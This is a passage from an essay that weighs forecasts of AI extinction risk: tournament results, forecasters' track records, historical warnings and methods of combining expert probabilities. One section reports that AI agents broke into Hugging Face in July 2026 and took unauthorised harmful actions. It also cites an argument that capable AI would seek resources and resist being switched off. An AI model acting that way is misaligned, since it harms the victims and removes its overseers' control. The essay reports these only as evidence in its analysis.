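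The seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares in the offering, for about $1.9 billion. This was less than 2% of what they owned, since six of them alone held about 1.45 billion shares before the sale, according to Mint's *IPO*.

Founders who expected a catastrophe might still keep some of their shares. They might want to sell more and enjoy the money while they could, but the sale raised an average of about $270 million per founder, already more than most people could spend in a lifetime. Companies and their banks also usually limit how much insiders can sell at first. And a founder who expected Anthropic to succeed if humanity survived would have good reason to keep the rest, whether he put the chance of extinction at 1% or 25%.

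### What insurers refuse to cover

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so their behaviour might seem more revealing than a founder's. Anthropic told investors that insurers may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI accident, individually and perhaps even as a whole industry. In late 2025, several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some of their policies.

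An insurer might exclude AI damage from its policies even if it thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose an AI accident has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The average loss is $500 million a year, which customers might be willing to pay for. But an insurer with $50 billion couldn't pay the claims if the accident happened. It can cover thousands of house fires because they rarely happen at once, whereas one faulty AI model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. Ordinary home insurance excludes war for much the same reason, even in countries that insurers consider peaceful.

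Insurers also have little past data for setting prices, and courts haven't settled who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. These are good reasons for an insurer to avoid the business even if it thinks AI is fairly safe. Insurers also wouldn't have to pay for extinction, since nobody would be left to file a claim.

### Saving for a future that may not come

Some pessimists have stopped saving for retirement. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It* with Yudkowsky, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he didn't put money into a retirement account because "I just don't expect the world to be around." Not saving fits Spence's theory better than giving up shares does, because someone who secretly expected to reach old age would risk poverty, while someone who expected to die first would lose little.

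Not saving for retirement is still imperfect evidence of belief in catastrophe. Many people who have never thought about AI don't save either, and spending the money now is pleasant. Dan Hendrycks gave the same magazine a different reason for not needing retirement savings. He expected everything to be automated by the time he could use them, if people were still around. An optimist who thought AI would make everyone rich could also decide not to save.

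Most people who warn about AI should keep saving for retirement, even if they are completely sincere. A 35-year-old's estimate of the chance that her savings will be useful at 65 depends heavily on how dangerous she thinks each year will be.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Chance that humanity survives 30 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

Hubinger's minimum of 10% over a decade corresponds to the first row if the risk stays constant. Someone with that belief might save a little less, but she would still need a pension in about three out of four cases. If her employer matched her contributions dollar for dollar, saving would make sense even at a 2% yearly risk. A person who gives a 10% p(doom) and has a retirement account isn't contradicting herself.

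Economists looked for the same behaviour during the Cold War. Joel Slemrod compared private saving in different rich countries with the share of people there who thought a world war was likely. He reported in 1990 that private saving was about 4.1 percentage points lower where that share was 10 percentage points higher.

That effect is too large for fear alone to explain. If people in a country save 10% of their income on average, and a tenth of them stop saving out of fear, the national rate falls by only one point, to 9%. For it to fall by 4.1 points, the frightened people would have to run up large debts, or others would have to save less too. Other differences between the countries, such as pensions or the age of their populations, probably explain some of the pattern.

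In 1993 Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett used a survey of individual Americans to report a link between declining fear of nuclear war and higher personal saving as the Cold War ended. Comparing people within one country avoids some of the earlier problems, but people who are generally optimistic may both fear war less and save more.

Even if the link is real, a similar fear of AI would be hard to see in national statistics. If a tenth of the population came to share Hubinger's view and saved a tenth less as a result, a national saving rate of 10% would fall to 9.9%.

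## How accurate have the forecasters been so far?

A researcher who stops saving for old age may have shown that she believes her forecast, but she can still be wrong. To judge accuracy, we need forecasts whose deadlines have passed. The best source of these for threats to humanity is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022.

### How the tournament worked

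From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered 59 questions about AI, nuclear war, disease, climate change and other threats. Many questions had several deadlines, ranging from 2024 to 2100. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether the people who did best on the questions with early deadlines would give different forecasts about extinction from the rest.

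The tournament had four stages. Participants first worked alone, giving probabilities and written reasons. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage, the organisers combined these into mixed teams, which discussed their disagreements and summarised the arguments on each side. Finally, each team read another team's summary, and its members could revise their forecasts one last time.

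The organisers offered each person between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on effort and accuracy. For deadlines after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers. They also gave prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The table shows the median answers of the superforecasters and the AI experts.

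| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fall in population below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', but by 2030 it was 200 times as high (one in 5,000 against one in a million). When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups still gave the largest share to AI.

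Estimates this small may depend on the format of the question. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it used percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying to readers of its announcement, expected a smaller effect among the participants, because the experts had mostly already considered the subject and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change the 0.38% estimate a great deal.

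### Why so few people changed their minds

Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. They suggest that people were instead looking for support for what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions because no result could embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

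The superforecasters didn't move either, and nobody will embarrass them in 2100, so the same explanation could apply to them.

Some participants blamed the format, which had them argue in written comments. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes a different account from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He wanted to concentrate on when AI would become dangerous, but the organisers had asked everyone to cover at least 15 questions.

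The experts may also have been unusual. According to a reader of the announcement, 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has worried about AI for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% estimate therefore isn't a reliable guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

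The participants who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. This would support the lower estimates if people who can predict opinions can also predict events a century away. But the superforecasters were better mainly at predicting each other's answers, and Hadshar points out that they are a small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

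### The first results

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could settle 38 of the 172 questions in its existential risk tournament, counting each deadline as a separate question. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that the worst surprises were about AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

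| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

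Both groups had thought these outcomes unlikely, but the superforecasters had thought them much less likely than the experts had. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who underestimated that would have been wrong four times. If we treat them as a single surprise, it was about 2.5 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters' (24.6 divided by 9.7). Multiplying the ratios between the two columns for all four outcomes would give about 65, but that would be right only if the outcomes were independent.

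Astral Codex Ten had pointed out an earlier error. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but by 2023 a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts may therefore have forecast AI more accurately partly because they tend to expect fast technical progress in general.

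Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

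But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Philip Tetlock had found something similar in a study, published in 2005, of 284 experts and about 29,000 political forecasts. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), those experts were overconfident and struggled to outperform even simple statistical models.

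The no-change rule's success isn't reassuring about extinction. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and a rule that always predicts no disaster does well on those. It would also give every catastrophe a probability of zero, including one that was about to happen.

### What can a correlation near zero show?

The institute also checked whether the people who did best on the 38 questions were more or less worried about long-run risks. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means there is no straight-line relationship. For AI and the other long-run risks, the correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

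A sample of this size can't rule out a modest relationship. Suppose the comparison for AI used the 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts who gave a probability of extinction. Even if there were no relationship, chance would often produce a correlation anywhere between −0.18 and 0.18.

The measure of accuracy is also noisy, which pushes correlations towards zero. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck, we would see half the true correlation, because the true figure is multiplied by the square root of that share. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.15, which is within the range chance could explain.

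Also, only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so a participant could score well by knowing that carbon capture was going slowly. That knowledge may not help anyone judge what a superintelligence would do.

The AI questions had a different weakness. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about AI's near future than about its dangers. If a worried forecaster and an unworried one both give the same exam result in 2024 a 20% chance, the outcome can't favour one forecast over the other.

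The near-zero correlation between accuracy and worry is still evidence against two confident claims. One is that we should trust the superforecasters' 0.38% because they are better at forecasting. Within this tournament, they weren't clearly better than the experts, and the most accurate participants weren't noticeably less worried. The other is that the surprises in AI have proved the worried side right. If that were true, we might expect the worried participants to have scored better, but they didn't.

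One reader of the institute's announcement thought that better forecasters might be more worried about AI. Some strong performers in a separate forecasting contest, including a group called Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that, because he shared their worries, he might have been noticing what he wanted to see.

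Underestimating AI progress also explains only part of the superforecasters' low numbers. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked what the risk would be if general AI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even on that assumption, the superforecasters' median was a sixth of the experts'.

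The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would be strong evidence that the experts better understand the pace of AI, but weaker evidence that they better understand the danger. The institute is also running a panel of experts who make repeated predictions about AI, which should provide some answers sooner.

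### Individual records

Many of the best-known commentators on AI did not take part in the tournament, and people usually judge them by one famous quotation. A fairer comparison would use only dated, checkable claims and count both hits and misses.

Daniel Kokotajlo probably has the most admired record among those who warn of AI catastrophe. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that predicted popular but erratic chatbots and training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Some advances came sooner than he expected. He predicted that AI would match human experts at the negotiation game *Diplomacy* in 2025, but a system from Meta finished in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. His prediction that propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate political territories by 2026 fits events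 much less well, and his admirers quote it less often.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a second scenario, *AI 2027*. AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, superintelligence follows within the year, and in one of the scenario's two endings it kills nearly everyone. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The best published scores that summer were about 75%.

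When Kokotajlo's group graded the scenario in early 2026, it judged that measured progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the descriptions of events were on track. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, putting it in early 2028. Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, so critics who treat 2027 as his central forecast are being a little unfair. But the 65% figure comes from the group's assessment of its own forecast, and the pace may not stay constant because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development.

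Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and worries about its risks, recorded her predictions for 2025 in a survey whose questions someone else later resolved. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. About a week after she answered, OpenAI announced a model that raised the best score from about 2% to about 24%.

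Her revenue forecast was much too low. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $17 billion by December 2025, and they reached $30.5 billion. She suspects the survey gave her too low a starting figure, $4.5 billion when the actual figure may have been $6.4 billion. Her growth rate applied to the higher figure would have given about $24 billion, still too low but much closer.

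Cotra's forecasts for 2026 remain open until 31 December. She gave a 10% chance that AI could almost fully automate AI research by then and a 0.5% chance of an irreversible loss of control. She expected that "nothing too crazy" would happen, so a year without a catastrophe would match her forecast. She stated this expectation partly because some people treat every such year as a failed prediction by those worried about AI.

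In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano, who both warn about AI, discussed one of the tournament's questions, whether AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% and Christiano about 8%, almost the same as the tournament's experts. Both thought it unlikely, but AI did win gold in 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those olympiads, and the models that won gold in 2025 all failed to solve that year's hardest problem. Judging him only on the gold medal question would therefore underrate his judgement.

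Yudkowsky made a much worse prediction around 1999, when he was about twenty. He expected advanced nanotechnology by roughly 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity. He later disowned his views from that period. Judging him mainly by them would be harsh, but anyone who counts his successes should also count this failure.

Hinton's best-known prediction was also wrong. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would be better at the job within five years. He added that it might take ten, which people who quote him often leave out. Ten years have now passed, and hospitals still need radiologists, whose work includes much more than reading scans. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The mistake suggests that he can overestimate how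 quickly AI will replace people. It is less relevant to his estimate of extinction risk, which depends mainly on whether humans could control a system more capable than themselves.

Sceptics have made both kinds of mistake too. LeCun said on a podcast in January 2022 that a machine trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer such questions, and because he had said "never", one success was enough to refute him. In 2023 he predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models that produce one word after another. The deadline is 2028, but companies would have to abandon their main products very quickly for him to be right.

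Marcus is harder to grade on his most famous claim. His 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* gave no date and no measure of what a wall would be. His critics cite what AI has learned to do since, and he can reply that models still make things up. He did better when he was specific. In early 2024 he predicted that the year would bring seven to ten GPT-4-level models, price wars, no reliable fix for false statements and no massive advance. Most of that happened. OpenAI announced the model that did so well on FrontierMath eleven days before his deadline, and whether his last prediction held depends on how one counts that model.

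None of these people has made enough comparable predictions for us to separate skill from luck. If 300 commentators each made five predictions by tossing a coin, about nine of them would get all five right, and those nine would probably get more press coverage than the rest. Both sides have at times overestimated and at times underestimated how fast AI would advance. This is a reason to prefer people who publish dated predictions and then grade them in public, as Cotra did, because we can at least see how wrong they were.

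### Have the intermediate warnings come true?

People who warn about AI also describe what should happen before a catastrophe. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable AI with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off, because both would help it reach that goal. The tournament's teams recorded similar arguments in 2022. They also recorded opposing arguments that AI systems wouldn't have ill intent and that people wouldn't put them in charge of critical systems, because that would look too risky.

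When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. This counts heavily against anyone who said that AI could only do what people told it to. It also weakens the reassurance that AI won't harm people because it has no ill intent, since an agent doesn't need to hate anyone to break into a company that has something it can use.

The break-in is much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. How much it should change someone's mind depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. She thinks an incident like this was 90% likely by now if a catastrophe is coming and 60% likely even if it isn't, because agents with internet access were bound to break into something eventually. The likelihood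 ratio is 1.5, so her estimate should rise to about 7%.

If she had thought such an incident only 10% likely in a safe world, the ratio would be 9 and her estimate should rise to about 32%. So the argument over the break-in is about how often AI agents would misbehave in a world where people eventually learn to control them. New technologies often fail in alarming ways before engineers make them reliable, which favours the smaller increase in her estimate. But that precedent may not apply to AI, which might become more capable than the engineers trying to fix it, as aircraft and boilers never did.

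General warnings are also easier to confirm. The tournament's teams listed nanobots, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies not yet invented as ways that AI might kill people, so some later incident was likely to resemble one of them. Omohundro's argument is more specific about why an AI would misbehave, but it had no deadline, so later events could hardly prove it wrong, though they could confirm it.

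An incident can make a catastrophe less likely if it frightens companies and governments into taking precautions. So someone could accept that the warnings described the danger correctly and still lower her estimate of the chance of catastrophe afterwards.

### Warnings of disaster in other fields

Another way to judge the warnings is to ask how often experts have been right about disasters in other fields. The examples below are all well known, so they may not be a representative sample.

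| Warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1960: The scientist and novelist C. P. Snow says that nuclear weapons will go off within ten years if the arms race continues | The arms race continued and no country used one in war |
| 1968: The biologist Paul Ehrlich says that hundreds of millions of people will starve in the 1970s | Famines killed far fewer, as farmers grew much more food |
| 1974: The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer | Scientists found severe damage over Antarctica in 1985, governments restricted the gases from 1987, and the layer is slowly recovering |
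| 1976: American health officials fear that a new swine flu could repeat the pandemic of 1918 | The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, and the pandemic never came |
| 1986: Engineers warn that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* fail | Managers launched it the next day, and it broke apart |
| 1990s: Programmers warn that computers will fail on 1 January 2000 | Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong |
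| 2005: The economist Raghuram Rajan warns that new financial products have made a severe crisis more likely | The banking system nearly collapsed in 2008 |

We can't turn this table into a success rate, because people remember warnings that came before a famous disaster and forget most of the others. In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy studied experts whom officials had ignored before disasters such as Hurricane Katrina. Their cases show that ignored experts are sometimes right, but not how often. The book could have contained the same ten stories if officials had ignored a thousand equally confident experts and only ten had been right.

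Judging a warning only by what happened is also unfair if the warning led people to prevent the disaster. If governments had acted on Molina and Rowland's warning before any damage appeared, it might look like a false alarm today. The opposite mistake is to excuse every failed warning by saying it prevented the disaster. Ehrlich can't easily make that excuse, because he thought it was already too late to prevent mass starvation.

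The computer failures predicted for 2000 are harder to classify. The repairs fixed real faults, so the programmers were right about the mechanism. But countries that had spent much less on repairs also had few serious problems, which suggests the danger was smaller than the most alarming predictions claimed. A similar comparison for AI would need both a world that heeded the warnings and one that ignored them.

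The successful warnings in the table were mostly about things that specialists could examine closely. The *Challenger* engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights, and chemists could test in a laboratory how the gases destroyed ozone. Snow and Ehrlich predicted how whole societies would behave, but societies adapted or showed restraint. Warnings about AI combine the two. Researchers can test whether a model deceives its users, but to forecast extinction they also have to predict what companies, governments and much more capable systems will do.

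Ehrlich and Snow are probably the closest comparisons for Hubinger and Yudkowsky, since they too predicted disasters on an unprecedented scale. Their failures are a good reason for caution about confident predictions with short deadlines, but a weaker argument against a forecast of a 10% chance, since events with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. Past predictions of human extinction have all failed too, but if one had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

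## How much should a warning count when nobody has money at stake?

Past warnings of disaster don't give us a success rate to apply to Hubinger's warning. A listener can still treat it as evidence, as she might treat the break-in at Hugging Face, by asking how much more likely Hubinger would be to give it if the risk were high than if it were low.

Suppose a share *s* of the people in his position would warn whatever they believed, perhaps to get attention or to help their employer. The others warn with probability *a* if the risk is high and *b* if it is low, since honest people can be mistaken. The likelihood ratio of a warning is then

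(*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Suppose an honest speaker has an 80% chance of warning if the risk is high and a 20% chance if it is low. If everyone is honest, a warning is four times as likely when the risk is high. A listener who thought there was a 5% chance that the risk was high, or odds of 1 to 19, should move to odds of 4 to 19 after hearing a warning, which is about 17%. If half of the speakers would have warned either way, a warning is only 1.5 times as likely when the risk is high, and her estimate should rise only to about 7%.

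Even if the risk is high, a catastrophe may not happen. Suppose a high risk means a 30% chance of catastrophe and a low risk means a 1% chance. Before the warning, she would have put the overall chance of catastrophe at about 2.5%.

| Share who would warn regardless | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the risk is high | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 17% | 6.0% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 10% | 3.9% |
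| 50% | 1.5 | 7% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 6% | 2.6% |
| Everyone | 1 | 5% | 2.5% |

Doubt about sincerity weakens a warning but doesn't turn it into evidence that the risk is low. The ratio approaches 1 as *s* rises, but it can't fall below 1 unless honest people are more likely to warn when the risk is low than when it is high. So a listener who decides that Amodei is only advertising should go back to her original 5% rather than drop to 1%.

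Reassurance works the same way. If half the people who play down the risk would do so regardless, and the other numbers are the same, hearing Jensen Huang dismiss it should lower her estimate from 5% to a little over 3%.

The share *s* depends on the speaker and on what is new in the warning. Coxon gave up stock to speak, so a listener might assign a lower *s* to him than to a chief executive. Yudkowsky has warned about AI for more than twenty years and would almost certainly do so again this year regardless of events, so his next warning should hardly change the views of anyone who has heard the others. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades before he started warning in 2023. Listeners could learn more from that change of mind than from his repeating the same figure since.

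### Why many warnings are not many pieces of evidence

Warnings about AI are not independent of each other, so their likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied. If one honest warning has a likelihood ratio of 4, ten independent ones have a combined ratio of about a million (4¹⁰), enough to turn a 5% suspicion into near certainty. Far more than ten people have warned about AI, so treating their warnings as independent would produce far too much confidence.

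The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. To find the combined ratio for the guru and one follower, we multiply the guru's ratio by

P(follower agrees | guru believes it and it is true) / P(follower agrees | guru believes it and it is false)

A blind follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the second ratio is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. Someone who repeats the guru only 80% of the time also adds nothing if he is just as likely to do so when the guru is wrong. Suppose instead that a colleague checks Hinton's reasoning and would endorse it 80% of the time if it were right and 60% if it were wrong. The ratio for her agreement is 1.33, which raises the listener's estimate from 17% to 22%.

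Statisticians have a similar result for numerical estimates. If *n* experts make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, their average is as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts count as about two.

| Experts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
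| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 (the AI Impacts survey) | 2,778 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of experts never exceeds 1/*r*, however many we add. Asking more people cancels only the errors that differ between them, so the errors they share stay in the average.

Nobody has measured *r* for forecasts of extinction, but it is probably high among people who warn. Many of them have read the same essays by Yudkowsky and Omohundro, and many know each other. If an argument they share is wrong, it will mislead all of them. Superforecasters also discuss their forecasts with each other and tend to reason from past frequencies, so the 89 in the 2022 tournament may also count as only a few independent forecasters. Correlated experts can still be right, as astronomers are when they all use the same theory of gravity.

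People also choose their field partly because of what they already believe. Suppose 1,000 researchers consider the risk from AI and 100 of them judge it serious. Half of those 100 go to work on AI safety, as do 9 of the other 900. The field then has 59 members, and 50 of them, or 85%, think the risk is serious, though only 10% of the original group did. There was a similar pattern in a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, where nearly three-quarters of specialists in the philosophy of religion leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall.

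The agreement among the 50 is weak evidence, because most of them agreed before they became experts. They could still be right, and they have probably studied the subject more closely than the 900 who dismissed it.

### Which experts should a layperson trust?

Goldman asks how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree about a technical question she can't judge herself. He suggests five kinds of evidence, beginning with the experts' arguments. She may be unable to check the premises, but she can notice whether one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman cautions that a quick, smooth reply may only show practice at debating. Yudkowsky has been answering objections for so long that he would be fluent whether or not he was right. LeCun's remark that Amodei is "completely deluded" doesn't answer any argument.

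She can also ask how many other experts agree with each side. As the guru example shows, a count is useful only if the experts are reliable and partly independent, and a small group can outweigh a larger one. AI researchers are also too divided for a count to settle much, as the AI Impacts survey showed.

Credentials are a third kind of evidence, since they reflect other experts' opinion of a person's competence. They don't favour either side here, because Hinton and Bengio, who warn of catastrophe, shared the Turing Award with LeCun, who rejects those warnings. The award was also for their work on neural networks, and a forecast of extinction depends just as much on how governments and companies will behave.

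Outsiders can often see interests and biases more easily. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. By this test, a listener should discount both Amodei and Huang and listen more to academics. But Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is more serious, because outsiders can hardly detect it. Researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence. AI safety researchers could do this without any of them noticing, and so could researchers who need investors to believe that AI is safe.

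Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and check. An expert who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something that other people don't. If a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, so we can check only the same person's other predictions. In 2030 we will learn which group of forecasters better understood the near future of AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far we should then trust that group about 2100.

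These tests give a listener reason to discount chief executives. They don't tell her whether to believe Bengio or the superforecasters.

### Superforecasters, domain experts or the arguments?

The case for deferring to superforecasters is that they earned their reputation on questions whose answers later became known, and few of them have careers that depend on AI. But those questions covered short periods. In the forecasting contest that made them famous, the average question stayed open for 214 days, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. A forecast made in 2023 about 2100 covers a period roughly 130 times as long. The same report cites work by Tetlock and others in which experts' 25-year forecasts still beat simple extrapolation on some questions, but did much worse than their two-year forecasts.

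Domain experts understand the technology better, and in the tournament they were less surprised by its progress. But they chose their field, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting how society will respond to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on neither group, since no tested method produced the numbers. A reader can study the arguments instead, but she will still find it hard to reach her own probability. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn. If she gives each a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a 53% chance. At 80% each, the chance falls to 26%, and at 50%, to less than 2%. Most people can't tell whether a claim about future AI deserves 50% or 90%. She could also overlook a route to catastrophe that skips some of the steps.

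The arguments are still worth studying, because she can learn from them what evidence should change her mind, which she can't learn from a number alone. Neither group has a strong enough case for her to rely on its forecasts alone, so she has reason to combine both groups' forecasts.

### Ways of combining forecasts

The tournament's medians for human extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The ordinary mean of the two is 1.69%. Another method converts each probability to odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), multiplies the odds together and takes the root:

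√(0.0038/0.9962 × 0.03/0.97) ≈ 0.0109

This is the *geometric mean of odds*, and it corresponds to a probability of about 1.07%.

The mean is the right way to combine forecasts if one group has the correct probability and we have no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. If either expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is the average of the two probabilities, 5.5%.

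The geometric method makes more sense if each expert has information the other lacks. An expert who says one in a million may know something that makes the event nearly impossible, but the ordinary mean of her forecast and a 10% forecast is still 5%, as if she had said zero. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.03%. If news quadruples both groups' odds, the geometric mean quadruples too, so it doesn't matter whether we combine the forecasts before or after the news. With the ordinary mean, the order slightly changes the answer (6.4% or 6.3% for these two groups).

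The geometric method's weakness is that one overconfident person can overrule everyone else. Prakash Narayanan put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". If we included him among a thousand experts, the geometric mean of odds would be zero whatever the others said. Someone certain of doom would have the opposite effect.

In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining about 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions and found the geometric method more accurate than the mean or the median. We can't assume this holds for extinction, where forecasts differ by factors of thousands and nobody can check the result.

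The median limits the effect of extreme answers but doesn't reflect how extreme they are. If 60 experts say 0.1% and 40 say 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 20%. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean for the main extinction question was more than three times the median.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, developed a way to weight experts by performance. The organiser asks each expert about quantities whose true values the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a low value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle estimate, and a high value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too low. An expert scores well if the true values fall within her ranges about as often as her percentages imply, and if the ranges are narrow enough to be useful. Experts with better scores get more weight on the question the organiser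 wants answered, and those below a cut-off may get none.

Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that supporters of performance weighting had often judged it on the same questions they used to set the weights. When he held some questions back, its advantage over equal weights was no longer clear. Colson and Cooke later took 33 studies, set the weights using some of the questions in each, and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting did better than equal weights in 26 of the studies.

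A simpler kind of performance weighting shows what this might mean for AI. The tournament's experts had given the four big surprises in AI an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Weighting the groups in that proportion would give the experts 72% of the weight and produce a combined forecast of about 2.3%. Using all 38 questions, on which the groups did about equally well, would leave the combined forecast near 1.7%. The method also needs test questions similar to the one we care about, and a question about an exam score in 2024 is very different from one about extinction.

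All these methods give an answer between 0.38% and 3%, so which people we include matters more than how we average them.

### When both sides debated for eight weeks

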